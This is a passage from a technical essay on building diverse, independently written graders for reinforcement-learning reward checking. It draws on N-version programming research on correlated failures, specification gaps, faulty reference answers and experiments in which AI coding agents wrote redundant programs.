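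Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding more versions would help, and the answer depends on the same quantity. In one of their cases, no more than 10% of builders fail on any input, and the average version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote of five cuts that failure rate by a factor of about 100, where independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five needed under independence. In another case, 60% of builders fail on the hard inputs, and every added version makes the vote worse, because a larger panel is more likely to give the majority's answer, which is wrong on those inputs. In a third case, seven versions are best, and adding more makes the vote less reliable. They proved that if no more than half the builders fail on any input, a vote is on average more reliable than a single version. They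 invented the difficulties in all these cases, since nobody had measured any.

Voting and comparing differ most on the mistakes that most builders make. Suppose that 60% of builders forget that a correct answer may end with a full stop. A single grader rejects such answers with probability 0.6, and a majority vote of three rejects them with probability 0.648. Two graders disagree about them with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, so a team that compares two versions has roughly an even chance of discovering a mistake that voting would make worse. If every builder makes the mistake, comparing versions cannot reveal it.

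### From the average to a particular pair

The formula gives the average over all possible pairs, but a team that adds a second grader gets one particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee emphasise that two particular versions may never fail on the same input, even if versions in general often fail together. A particular combination can also do worse than average. Littlewood and colleagues note that although voting helped on average in the launch interceptor experiment, some votes among three versions were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

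Estimating $\theta$ for a new grader takes many separately written programs, even for a single input. Littlewood and colleagues therefore thought the model could explain why failures coincide but was of little use for predicting how often they will. Cheap AI-written code may change this. A team could have a language model write fifty graders and count how many get each test answer wrong. The team would need to know the correct verdicts, and the resulting $\theta$ would describe that language model's mistakes, which another builder might not make.

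The original model also describes versions at a single moment. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends it to versions still being debugged, which become more reliable but may also become more alike. This can easily happen when both builders of a grader are given the same test file, because testing against it removes the faults it covers from both versions and leaves both with the faults it misses.

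### Versions that find different things hard

The variance term assumes that both versions come from the same population of builders. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. They suppose that the builders follow two different methods, A and B, which might differ in programming language, algorithm or testing regime. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a version from each fails on the same input is

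$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, and vice versa, the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller describe this as theoretically possible.

Suppose that each method in the worked example has its own 1% of hard answers, with the same difficulties as before. If the two sets do not overlap, joint failures happen on about 0.0000002 of answers, roughly a sixth of the independence figure. If the sets share half their answers, joint failures happen on about 0.00005, which is 41 times the independence figure. The covariance is zero when the sets share exactly 1% of their answers, the overlap expected if hard answers were scattered at random. A negative covariance therefore requires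 the sets to overlap less than they would by chance. However, answers are often hard for reasons unrelated to the method. For example, an answer with two possible readings is hard to grade in both Python and Rust.

Using two methods can still reduce joint failures when the covariance is positive, as long as it is smaller than the variance. In the example where the two methods have half their hard answers in common, a pair with one version from each method fails together half as often as a pair built by the same method.

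At least one real case shows strongly negative correlation, and it suggests a design for graders. Bishop reports a follow-up to the European reactor protection project in which researchers switched individual faults on and off and counted how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than chance would predict. In those pairs, the two programs made opposite errors on a yes-or-no output. One program's fault could only produce a 1 where the right value was 0, and the other's could only produce a 0 where the right value was 1, so at least one program was always right.

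A strict grader and a lenient grader can also be paired so that they rarely fail on the same answer. A strict grader that compares characters makes nearly all its errors by rejecting correct answers, while a lenient one, with generous normalisation and a loose numeric tolerance, would make most of its errors by accepting wrong ones. No answer can be both correct and wrong, so to the extent that each grader makes only its own kind of error, they cannot both misgrade the same answer. In that case, any answer the strict grader accepts is right and any answer the lenient one rejects is wrong. A person needs to check only the answers that the lenient grader accepts and the strict one rejects, though there may be a great many of those. A mistaken reference answer would still cause both graders to fail together. Even so, this is a more definite way to reduce joint failures than asking a second builder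 to use a different language.

Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods among versions for certain systems that fail only if every version fails. For three versions that vote, they found no simple rule that avoids relying on conditions nobody can check in practice.

### One bit of output

Eckhardt and Lee count any joint failure as a failure of the system, whether or not the versions produce the same wrong output. That distinction matters a great deal for a comparator that reports disagreements. Susan Brilliant and Knight analysed back-to-back testing, which they call comparison testing. If two versions fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, the comparator exposes both faults at once, but if their wrong outputs match, it cannot distinguish that input from one both versions handled correctly.

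Each launch interceptor program produced 241 results, so two programs could both be wrong and still differ, for example if one miscalculated the third launch condition and the other the ninth. Two pass/fail graders that are both wrong about an answer always agree, so the comparator can't detect the error, even when their faults are unrelated.

For a million answers, the worked example gives these counts:

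| Outcome for two graders | If they failed independently | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 997,803 | 997,902 |
| Exactly one wrong, so they disagree | 2,196 | 1,998 |
| Both wrong, so they agree | 1 | 100 |

A team that watched only the disagreements would see 1,998 where it expected 2,196, which looks like slightly good news, while the number of errors it cannot see is about 83 times what it assumed. The count of disagreements alone therefore cannot show whether two graders fail independently. To find out, the team needs a sample of answers on which the graders agree and whose correct verdict someone has established in another way.

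One partial remedy is to have the graders output more than a verdict. Bishop notes that comparing versions finds more faults if they expose some of their intermediate calculations. A maths grader could report the answer it extracted, the normalised form and the comparison that decided the verdict. Suppose that two graders both reject a correct "0.5", one because it extracted "0.5." with the full stop and the other because it extracted nothing. Comparing their extracted answers would reveal a fault that comparing their verdicts would miss. If both graders made the same mistake at the same step, however, the fault would still go unnoticed because their intermediate results would also match.

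When two versions give the same wrong output on one input, comparing them misses the error there, but other inputs can still expose the faults behind it. Brilliant and Knight found that pairs of faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare among the launch interceptor programs. Much more often, two faults produced the same wrong output on some inputs while each caused failures of its own on others. Comparison can detect those separate failures, and repairing the fault behind one of them also removes the hidden failures it causes. The 100 silent errors in the table are therefore a poor measure of what comparison can achieve with a large and varied set of answers.

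Agreement between versions becomes weaker evidence of correctness as comparison and repair continue. Brilliant and Knight criticise an earlier analysis for assuming that two versions are always more likely to disagree than to fail identically. They accept that this is reasonable when comparison begins, but each repair removes a fault that caused disagreements. After exhaustive comparison the versions never disagree, so any remaining failures are shared by both. A long run of agreement late in the process therefore shows that comparison has found what it can, but does not measure the rate of remaining errors.

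### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Money spent on a second grader could be spent on something else. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions are often the better buy, even though their failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) set out his reasoning and then dispute it in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. Hatton compares three versions of ordinary quality, joined by a vote, with a single state-of-the-art version that has received all the effort. He concludes that the vote improves on one ordinary version by a larger factor than the state-of-the-art version does, and that the vote's advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

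Voting among the launch interceptor programs cut failures by a factor of about 19, based on Littlewood and colleagues' unrounded rates. To match that, a single version would have to be about 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one, and few development methods can be relied on to achieve this.

Littlewood and colleagues tested Hatton's claim that the advantage of voting grows as development improves. They removed the worst launch interceptor programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the gain from voting. The gain fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then climbed unevenly to 92 after fifteen. The final figure supports Hatton, but it comes from only twelve programs and depends on about four tests in a million on which two of them failed together.

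The NASA navigation programs showed the opposite tendency. Across six conditions of the aircraft's sensors, a vote of three versions was between 2 and 64 times as reliable as a single version, and the gain was smallest in the condition where single versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to show how the gain changes as versions improve. They conclude that it may rise or fall, and that predicting which is very hard, if possible at all.

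Bishop makes a similar argument to Hatton's, using the chance that a version has no faults. If that chance is 50%, a vote of three versions is no safer than a single program. If it is 90%, the vote is about 3 times less risky, and if it is 99%, about 30 times. The calculation assumes that whether one version has faults is independent of whether the others do. For graders, a wrong reference answer or a faulty parser in a shared library breaks that assumption.

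The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that extra versions improve reliability too little to be cost-effective compared with other forms of fault tolerance. It cites a 2001 article in *IEEE Software* by Lui Sha, who concluded that a team with a limited schedule and budget should almost always put everything into one implementation rather than divide it among three that vote.

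The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because further work on one program helps less as the program improves. In a large collection of problem reports for IBM systems, which Littlewood and colleagues cite in their 2001 review, a third of the faults were so rare that each would show up only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one of those faults improves the program very little, so at that stage a second version may be a better use of effort. When a program has frequent faults, ordinary testing finds them quickly and each repair makes a noticeable difference. Rule-based maths graders that accept only 86% of correct answers are clearly in this second group.

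Hatton and Sha, however, were both discussing versions that vote in service. Writing a second grader to expose faults before training is part of the effort spent on one good grader, because the repairs go into whichever version the team keeps. Two versions also cost less than twice as much as one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a team writes the requirements only once and may save on verification by testing the versions against each other, although removing ambiguities from the requirements may take more work. When a language model writes the code, programming costs almost nothing, and the remaining cost is mostly for writing the specification and paying people to investigate disagreements.

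An even easier way to get a second opinion is to run the same version twice on differently expressed input. Paul Ammann and Knight tried this on seven faults from the launch interceptor programs. When a program failed, they moved each radar point a tiny distance and ran the program again. At every setting they tried, four of the faults stopped causing failures. With three retries and the largest displacement, the failure rates from the other three fell to 75%, 7% and 3% of what they had been. They assumed a perfect test for deciding when to retry, which no grader has. But a grader's builder can compare verdicts on an answer and on an equivalent rewrite of it, as Xin did with reference answers. If the verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong. This requires no second builder, so a team should probably do it first and then judge a second version by the additional mistakes it finds. The comparison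 misses any mistake that the grader makes on every form of the answer.

### What testing can establish

Extra versions appeal to engineers partly because, if the versions failed independently, engineers could claim a reliability too high to measure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, examine this idea for systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to keep the probability of failure in a ten-hour flight below one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. A team would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if it tested one copy, and 114 years if it tested 10,000.

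If three versions fail independently, a team can calculate the failure rate of their majority vote from the rates of the individual versions. When each version fails on one execution in a million, which the team can check by testing, the vote fails about three times in a trillion executions, and the team doesn't need to test for a rate that low. If the failures aren't independent, the team must also know how often each pair of versions fails together. The vote fails whenever a pair does, so each pair's joint failure rate must be at least as low as the rate claimed for the whole system. Measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system would have taken.

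Butler and Finelli show that even a long test can mislead. Suppose a single version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A team that tests for 100 years will most likely see no joint failure and may conclude that the versions are independent. It would then calculate a joint failure rate of three in ten billion hours, when the true rate is over 300 times as high. Experiments can refute independence where failures are frequent enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot confirm it for systems that almost never fail.

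Graders need far less reliability than aircraft controls, so a team can measure a grader's reliability instead of assuming that versions fail independently. A program with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ random tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 1% gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than $p$. Littlewood and colleagues give about 4,600 tests for a rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. A team with a second grader can apply the same arithmetic to the answers on which both graders agree.

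Most of the effort goes into establishing the correct verdicts. Each answer in the sample needs a verdict from a source other than the two graders, and that source must be wrong less often than the rate being measured. For a rate of one in 1,000, carefully checking a few thousand answers is realistic. For one in 10,000, the people checking would probably make more errors than the graders.

The sample must also resemble the answers that the graders will see in use, and those answers change during training. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs keep arriving with the same frequencies. Butler and Finelli also assume a constant failure rate, and note that a changing one would require testing at each point in time. In the worked example, if the policy goes from writing hard answers 1% of the time to 20% of the time, the silent joint failures rise from 100 to about 2,000 in a million, although neither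 grader has changed. If the policy finds a kind of wrong answer that both graders accept, the average over possible builders no longer matters, because this pair will accept it every time. A measurement made before training therefore covers only the answers that the policy was writing then, and the team has to repeat it on answers from later in the run.

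## Writing the specification and keeping the builders apart

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes builders who share nothing but the task. Real builders also share a specification, and usually a library, some example cases and an answer key. The specification is the first source of shared errors, because a builder who follows it reproduces whatever is wrong with it. If it contains a rule to ignore units, every version that follows the rule accepts "3 minutes" when the correct answer is "3 hours", and the versions disagree only if a builder fails to follow it.

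Bishop identifies the specification as the major cause of similar faults in most of the early experiments. It was usually incomplete or ambiguous, so programmers had to make choices that its writers had not foreseen. If they choose differently, comparing the versions reveals the gap. In the European reactor protection project, all the faults that the comparison first found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. The three teams had interpreted the text differently, so five faults were in only one version and two were in two versions. A gap that every builder fills in the same way is more dangerous, because the versions then agree and the comparison misses it.

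### What a grader specification has to settle

Research papers often describe a grader in one sentence. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) reports training on about 17,000 maths problems with integer answers. Its grader extracts the final answer with one of two text patterns and checks whether it equals the reference. That is enough for a reader of the paper, but two builders working from that description would have to guess which number counts if a response contains both patterns, and whether "1,000" and "1000.0" equal 1000. If the answers are not limited to integers, the specification has to settle at least the following.

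| Decision | Case that forces it |
|---|---|
| Which answer is final | The policy boxes 7, notices a mistake and then boxes 9 |
| Which notations count | "5 × 10⁻¹" or "2/4", where the reference is "1/2" |
| How close is close enough | "0.6667" for "2/3", but also "10,001" for "10,000" |
| Units | "3" or "180 minutes", where the reference is "3 hours" |
| Several correct answers | "−2, 2" for "2, −2", or "2" alone |
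| Slow comparisons | The algebra package is still running after five seconds |
| Malformed output | An empty box, an unclosed box, or the right number outside any box |

Graders in common use handle these cases differently. When Xin rewrote 326 reference answers in scientific notation, Math-Verify accepted all of them when configured to read LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, and none when configured to read plain expressions. The two configurations also disagreed on every unreduced fraction, such as "2/4". The string-based grader rejected every boxed answer, because it only normalises answers and leaves extraction to another program. Xin does not count these differences as defects, since each grader behaves as designed. Neither verdict on "2/4" is wrong until someone decides what the grader is for. The answer may deserve the reward in a question about probability,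 but not in one that asks for lowest terms.

Timeouts and crashes need their own outcome, separate from "reject". Xin gave each check five seconds and recorded timeouts and crashes separately from rejections. One of the four graders returned no verdict on any of 2,062 unreduced fractions. If crashes counted as rejections, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer of some kind would appear to have no false positives on that kind. If the specification does not cover crashes, most builders will probably write an error handler that returns 0. A correct answer that crashes both versions then gets no reward, and the comparator reports agreement.

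### An omission that two builders fill in the same way

Suppose the specification contains the sentence "Numerical answers may differ from the reference by rounding, to four significant figures." Its writer was thinking of a policy that answers "0.6667" where the reference is "2/3", and did not consider whole numbers.

The first builder turns the sentence into a relative tolerance, so that the grader accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ if

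$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

The second builder rounds both numbers to four significant figures and checks whether the results are equal. The two methods share no code, and both accept "0.6667" for "2/3".

Suppose a question requires the number of ways to choose 8 people out of 16 when one particular group of eight is not allowed. There are 12,870 groups of eight, so the answer is 12,869. The policy misses the exclusion and answers 12,870. The first grader accepts this answer because it is off by 1 and the tolerance is 1.2869. The second grader accepts it because it rounds 12,869 to 12,870. Both builders followed the specification, and the comparator finds no disagreement.

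Only one of Xin's four graders has this fault, so a second builder might well expose it, but a team should not have to rely on that. One more sentence in the specification would prevent it, by requiring the answer to equal the reference exactly when the reference is a whole number. The specification should also give at least one answer to accept and one to reject for each decision, since a writer who has to invent an answer to reject is more likely to think of 12,870.

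### What else the versions share

| Shared item | How it can cause a joint failure | How to separate the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Every version compares with the same wrong answer | Obtain second answers from another source, at least for a sample |
| Symbolic-maths library | It misreads an expression before any version compares it | Have one version use another library or none |
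| Test harness | It cuts off or alters the policy's text before the versions receive it | Pass the raw text on, and have each builder write the code that reads it |
| Example cases | Every builder tests the same cases and overlooks the same others | Share a few examples as explanation, and use different acceptance tests |
| Documentation | Builders copy the same flawed snippet or convention | Keep existing graders out of reach, and record what each builder consulted |
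| Answers to questions | One builder's idea reaches the others | Answer in writing, and only about the requirements |

The library row is easy to underestimate because libraries have their own dependencies. Math-Verify parses expressions with the ANTLR4 runtime, and Xin had to pin the runtime's version because the grader behaves differently with other versions. Two graders with completely different comparison code can still fail together if both parse expressions with this runtime.

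Reference material is harder to keep separate. Knight and Leveson did not restrict what their students read, and expected them to consult geometry books and perhaps mathematicians. Two students might use the same book, but they argued that two separate companies might do so too. That was reasonable in an experiment meant to resemble industry, but a team that wants its graders to differ has reason to be stricter.

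A component that the organisers supply to prevent problems can also cause them. Knight and Leveson, for example, supplied a function that compares real numbers to six significant digits. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI coding agents the same function, along with the original specification and its fifteen examples, and the function made an ambiguity in the specification matter.

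One launch condition holds if three points form an angle smaller than $\pi - \varepsilon$ or larger than $\pi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an input. The glossary lets the programmer measure the angle clockwise or counterclockwise. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can when numbers are compared to six digits. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 3.14 and the angle measured in one direction is 0.001592 radians. It has to be below $\pi - \varepsilon = 0.00159265$, and six digits are enough to show that it is. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.2815933 and has to exceed $\pi + \varepsilon = 6.2815927$. To six digits both numbers are 6.28159, so the comparison function treats them as equal and the condition fails.

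Some versions written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle the second way, while the program that supplied the correct answers measured it the first way. Ron and his colleagues counted the discrepancies as failures, although the glossary permits both methods. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification carefully without removing this ambiguity. A grader that compares decimals through a shared helper function could have a similar problem if, for instance, one builder compares an answer with the reference and another compares the reciprocals of the two.

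### Rules for questions and tests

Builders will have questions, and ideas are likely to pass between them through the answers. Knight and Leveson's rule of answering only by email prevents spoken hints and leaves a record of what each builder learned.

They sent an answer to all the programmers only if the question had revealed a general flaw in the specification. If the coordinator corrects a flaw for only one builder, the versions implement different specifications, and the comparator reports disagreements that no builder's mistake caused. But if every answer goes to everyone, a question such as "Should I convert fractions to decimals first?" reveals one builder's plan to all the others.

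Giving each version a different acceptance test keeps the versions from losing the same faults, but each version may then keep faults that another version's test would have caught. A team that wants good graders, rather than a measurement of dependence, can run every version on all the tests after the first comparison. All the builders had the same fifteen worked examples, which makes sense because the examples explain the specification. There should be few of them, because builders also fit their code to examples, as the Hong Kong team did when it hard-coded results to suit a test case.

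These rules work only if there are few questions. According to Bishop, teams in the NASA navigation study asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the later flight-control study by Iowa and Rockwell. With twenty teams, the NASA coordinators handled about 3,000 questions. Nobody can check that many answers for hints, so a vague specification, which prompts more questions, also weakens the separation between builders. After sending a correction to everyone, the coordinator should confirm that each builder acted on it.

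The same rules apply to language models that write graders, with some additions. Each model needs its own workspace, without access to the other versions or the grader already in use. The prompt can also unintentionally influence the design, for example by suggesting that the model "normalise the string, then try SymPy" (a symbolic-maths package). Ron and colleagues' prompts suggested no algorithm and contained no code skeleton. These rules cannot make models independent if they learned from the same training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a weakness of their design.

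### Writing the specification twice

Knight and Leveson thought it obvious that design specifications must be "redundant and independent" if the versions are to avoid common design faults, although they used a single specification themselves. In one of two earlier attempts at redundancy that they describe, C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two independent specifications written in a formal language, whose meaning is exact enough for mathematical proof. Before any programming began, they used formal methods to check the two for consistency and fixed the faults this revealed. This applied N-version programming to the requirements, to expose faults rather than mask them.

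John Kelly and Avizienis had specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only". If the writer misunderstood the problem, changing the notation would not help, and if the writer forgot a case, it was probably missing from all three. Knight and Leveson also report that the experiment produced 21 related faults.

Bishop concludes from these and other projects that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous specifications. The benefit of using several specifications is less certain, because they may not be equivalent, and then the versions solve different problems. He expects projects to use one good specification unless someone can prove that the alternatives are equivalent.

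A simpler version of Ramamoorthy's method for a grader is to have two people separately write down fifty answers with the verdict each should get. Before anyone writes code, they compare lists and give verdicts on each other's answers. If one person would accept "2/4" and the other would not, the specification has a gap. This would reveal the whole-number fault only if at least one of them thought of a large whole number.

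Even with redundant specifications, there is a larger risk that software diversity will produce what Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification". Bishop suggests making systems diverse at a higher level, with protections that work in functionally different ways. For a grader, that could mean adding a second grader that does not use the reference answer. If the question is to solve an equation, the second grader can substitute the policy's answer into the equation. This works only for questions whose answers are easy to check directly.

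### Wrong reference answers

A grader receives the reference answer as an input, so any number of correct versions given the same wrong reference will produce the same wrong verdict. Better builders, if anything, make the error harder to detect, since only a bug could make one version disagree. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe errors in the checking code as often fixable engineering issues and errors in the reference data as the persistent bottleneck.

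The highest measured error rates come from text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in English into a database query. The reference is a query written by a person, and a grader typically runs both queries and compares the results. Zhu and Kang took a random sample of 600 questions from the training set of BIRD, a widely used collection. One researcher proposed a correction and another checked it, repeating the process until the correction passed. They corrected 372 of the 600 questions, or 62%. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

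Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 questions in a BIRD test set, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions with public references in a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent checked each question and its reference query against the database. Human experts then judged every case the agent flagged and looked for more examples of the same patterns.

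One question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The reference query passes the latitude first to a database function that takes the longitude first, so it looks up a place in northern Ukraine. Every faithful grader will therefore reject a correct query from the policy.

These percentages depend on what the auditors count. Jin and Zhu include ambiguous questions, and an earlier audit reported errors in 32.3% of the same BIRD test set. Zhu and Kang worked on both of the newer audits, so neither independently confirms the other. Even the lowest figure is far above the error rate a team would tolerate in the grader's code. BIRD's developers had already used double-blind annotation and expert review, so a second annotator does not guarantee a correct reference.

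Maths and science reference answers seem to be better, though not good. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro look for all the valid answers to maths problems on which a model's answer had not matched the key, and it judged that the key was missing at least one for 9.0% of them. The rate for all problems is probably lower, since incomplete keys are more common among these mismatches. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had several defensible answers. For example, one about metal fatigue requires a maximum number of load cycles, for which one million and ten million are both standard choices, but the key assumes ten million.

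*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the faulty answers in the same benchmark into incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous and badly formatted ones. A second grader might expose the badly formatted answers, because two parsers may read a garbled expression differently. It will not expose the other three kinds, because both graders compare submissions with those answers in the same way.

Taking a second reference from another dataset may not help either. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million training items to their origins and found that more than 99.7% came from 20 original sources. Developers build new datasets by filtering, rewriting and merging old ones, so two copies of a question may agree because they inherited the same mistake. Differing answers are still useful, because at least one may well be wrong, and the paper uses the share of questions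 with consistent answers as one measure of a dataset's quality.

Finding a wrong reference answer requires answering the question again, because a second comparison against the same reference would repeat the error. One inexpensive way is to have several language models answer each question and then review the questions where nearly all of them disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used this method on three statistics exams, with a manual review of every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in one exam and none in the other two exams. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, depended on images or referred to other questions. The method cannot find a wrong key that the models agree with.

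*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) adds a statistical test, which assumes that each model answers a question correctly with a probability equal to its overall accuracy. If five models are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all five should miss a given question only once in 100,000 questions, so a question they all miss is worth checking. But the independence assumption fails here too, because many models miss the same hard questions. Agreement on a wrong answer is therefore a more useful signal. Models that cannot solve a hard question may give different answers, while five models that all choose option C when the key is A suggest that the key is wrong or the question ambiguous. A person still has to decide whether the key or question is at fault, and Gupta and Joshi found no remedy for wrong references other than checking them again.

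### Signs that the separation has failed

Agreement alone is not a sign of a leak, because good versions agree whenever both are right. Xin's string-based grader and the grader with the loose tolerance disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both judged. The second grader made no mistakes on those rewrites, so the low rate means only that the first rarely made any.

Identical failures show that versions are not independent, but they do not show whether the builders copied each other or misunderstood the same thing. Ron and his colleagues examined 146 pairs of versions written in different programming languages, in which both versions failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. As far as the design could ensure, none of the agents had seen another's code. The most common mistake was a misunderstanding of geometry that made the program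 compute the wrong circle around three points.

Matching choices that neither the specification nor the problem explains suggest that two versions were not written independently. Two builders may both forget to handle the full stop at the end of a sentence, but they are unlikely to decide separately to reject every answer longer than 64 characters. They are also unlikely to make the same spelling mistake in an error message, write the same branch of code that can never run, or put a long list of text patterns in the same arbitrary order. A team can look for such matches by reading the versions side by side and by testing them on strange inputs that the specification deliberately doesn't cover, such as an answer that consists only of brackets.

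If the team finds such a match, it should check the question log, the documents each builder consulted and the workspace access records. The source may be harmless, such as a snippet from a public manual, but both versions then contain any fault in the snippet. The team should treat the two versions as one wherever they share the copied part, until someone replaces it in one of them.

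## Choosing who writes each version

Builders who never see each other's work can still make the same mistakes, and how often they do depends partly on who they are. A team that wants two graders can use two groups of programmers, a programmer and an AI coding agent (a language model with tools for writing files, running programs and fixing what fails), or two different agents. It can also ask one agent for two versions, in different programming languages or from different prompts. Agents have made extra versions easy to produce, so the choice now depends mostly on which of these differences reduce coincident failures.

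The first attempts to have language models write the versions did not address that question. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that asks a model for C or Go variants of a working C function and keeps only those that a formal checker proves behave like the original. The tool produced 234 proven variants of 30 functions from cryptography and multimedia libraries. These variants can protect a program against compiler bugs because a compiler rarely mistranslates differently written code in the same way. But every variant inherits any mistake in the original function, so the experiment could not show whether models misread a specification in the same way.

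### Agents write the launch interceptor program

Three of the same researchers later gave coding agents the specification from the 1986 experiment. Ron and colleagues used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test like the one the students had faced. Of the other 21, 12 never delivered the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave wrong answers.

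On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. If the versions had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on 115.36 inputs. The observed number was 429, which is 29.20 standard deviations higher. The dependence is even stronger than this comparison suggests, because one poor version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the predicted coincidences. Without it, the prediction drops to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

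Nearly all the coincident failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. If the points form a triangle with no angle over 90 degrees, that is the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three. If one angle is over 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. Many agents used the circumscribed circle in every case. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circumscribed circle has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, the points fit, but the faulty program computes that they don't.

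The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those versions had no other failures. Two other versions both failed on another 10 inputs, probably because of the ambiguous angle in the specification. Together these make up all 429 inputs.

Changing the language or the agent did little to make the versions' failures more independent. The table below excludes pairs in which either version never failed. Its figures for same-language pairs are calculated from the published totals.

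| Pair of versions | Pairs in which both failed at least once | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) |

### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let each group vote. Groups averaged 130.99 failures, compared with 387.44 for single versions, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

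Voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one version, but only a sixth of those from the shared circle mistake. On average, the circle mistake caused 157 of a single version's failures and everything else caused 230. After voting, the circle mistake still caused 131, while everything else caused fewer than one.

Most of the peculiar failures came from the version that failed 10,469 times. Another thousand random acceptance tests would almost certainly have rejected it. Without that version, a single program fails 173 times on average and a group of three fails 123 times, so voting improves reliability by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 3 for the full set of versions.

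No group failed more than 419 times, far fewer than the worst single version. But 419 inputs trigger the circle mistake, and a group fails on all of them if two of its members made that mistake. This happened in 5,406 groups, or 31%. Larger groups would reduce this share slowly, to about 27% with groups of five.

Comparing versions to expose faults works better here than voting. In 540 of the 1,128 possible pairs (48%), one version has the circle mistake and the other does not, so they disagree on all 419 inputs and someone can find the cause. In 153 pairs (14%), both versions have the mistake, and comparing them does not reveal it. Of the 5,406 groups of three in which most versions have the mistake, 4,590 include one version without it, so a team that records minority votes would usually discover the problem.

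The choice of agent mattered more than it appears from either table. All 11 Codex versions that passed the acceptance test were free of failures, so the 18 versions with the circle mistake came from the other 37. A team that excluded Codex would be choosing from versions of which almost half share the same mistake, and at that share a vote of three gains almost nothing over a single version. Eleven programs for one problem are too few to show that Codex is the best agent, but they do show how much the value of an extra version can depend on which agents are available.

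### Contest problems with known answers

One program can't show whether agents share mistakes in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) instead tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems that earlier models had found neither trivial nor hopeless. They asked each model to solve every problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They collected five solutions for each combination of problem, model, language and prompt, and discarded the 40.8% that failed three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would.

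To measure how well voting works, Nogueira and colleagues compare the improvement it achieves with the improvement it would achieve if the versions failed independently:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{single}}$ is the average chance that one solution passes every test for its problem, $R_{\text{vote}}$ is the chance that the majority does, and $R_{\text{independent}}$ is what that chance would be if failures were independent. A value of 1 means that voting improves on a single solution as much as it would with independent failures, and 0 means that it gives no improvement.

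| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness with three versions | Effectiveness with five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
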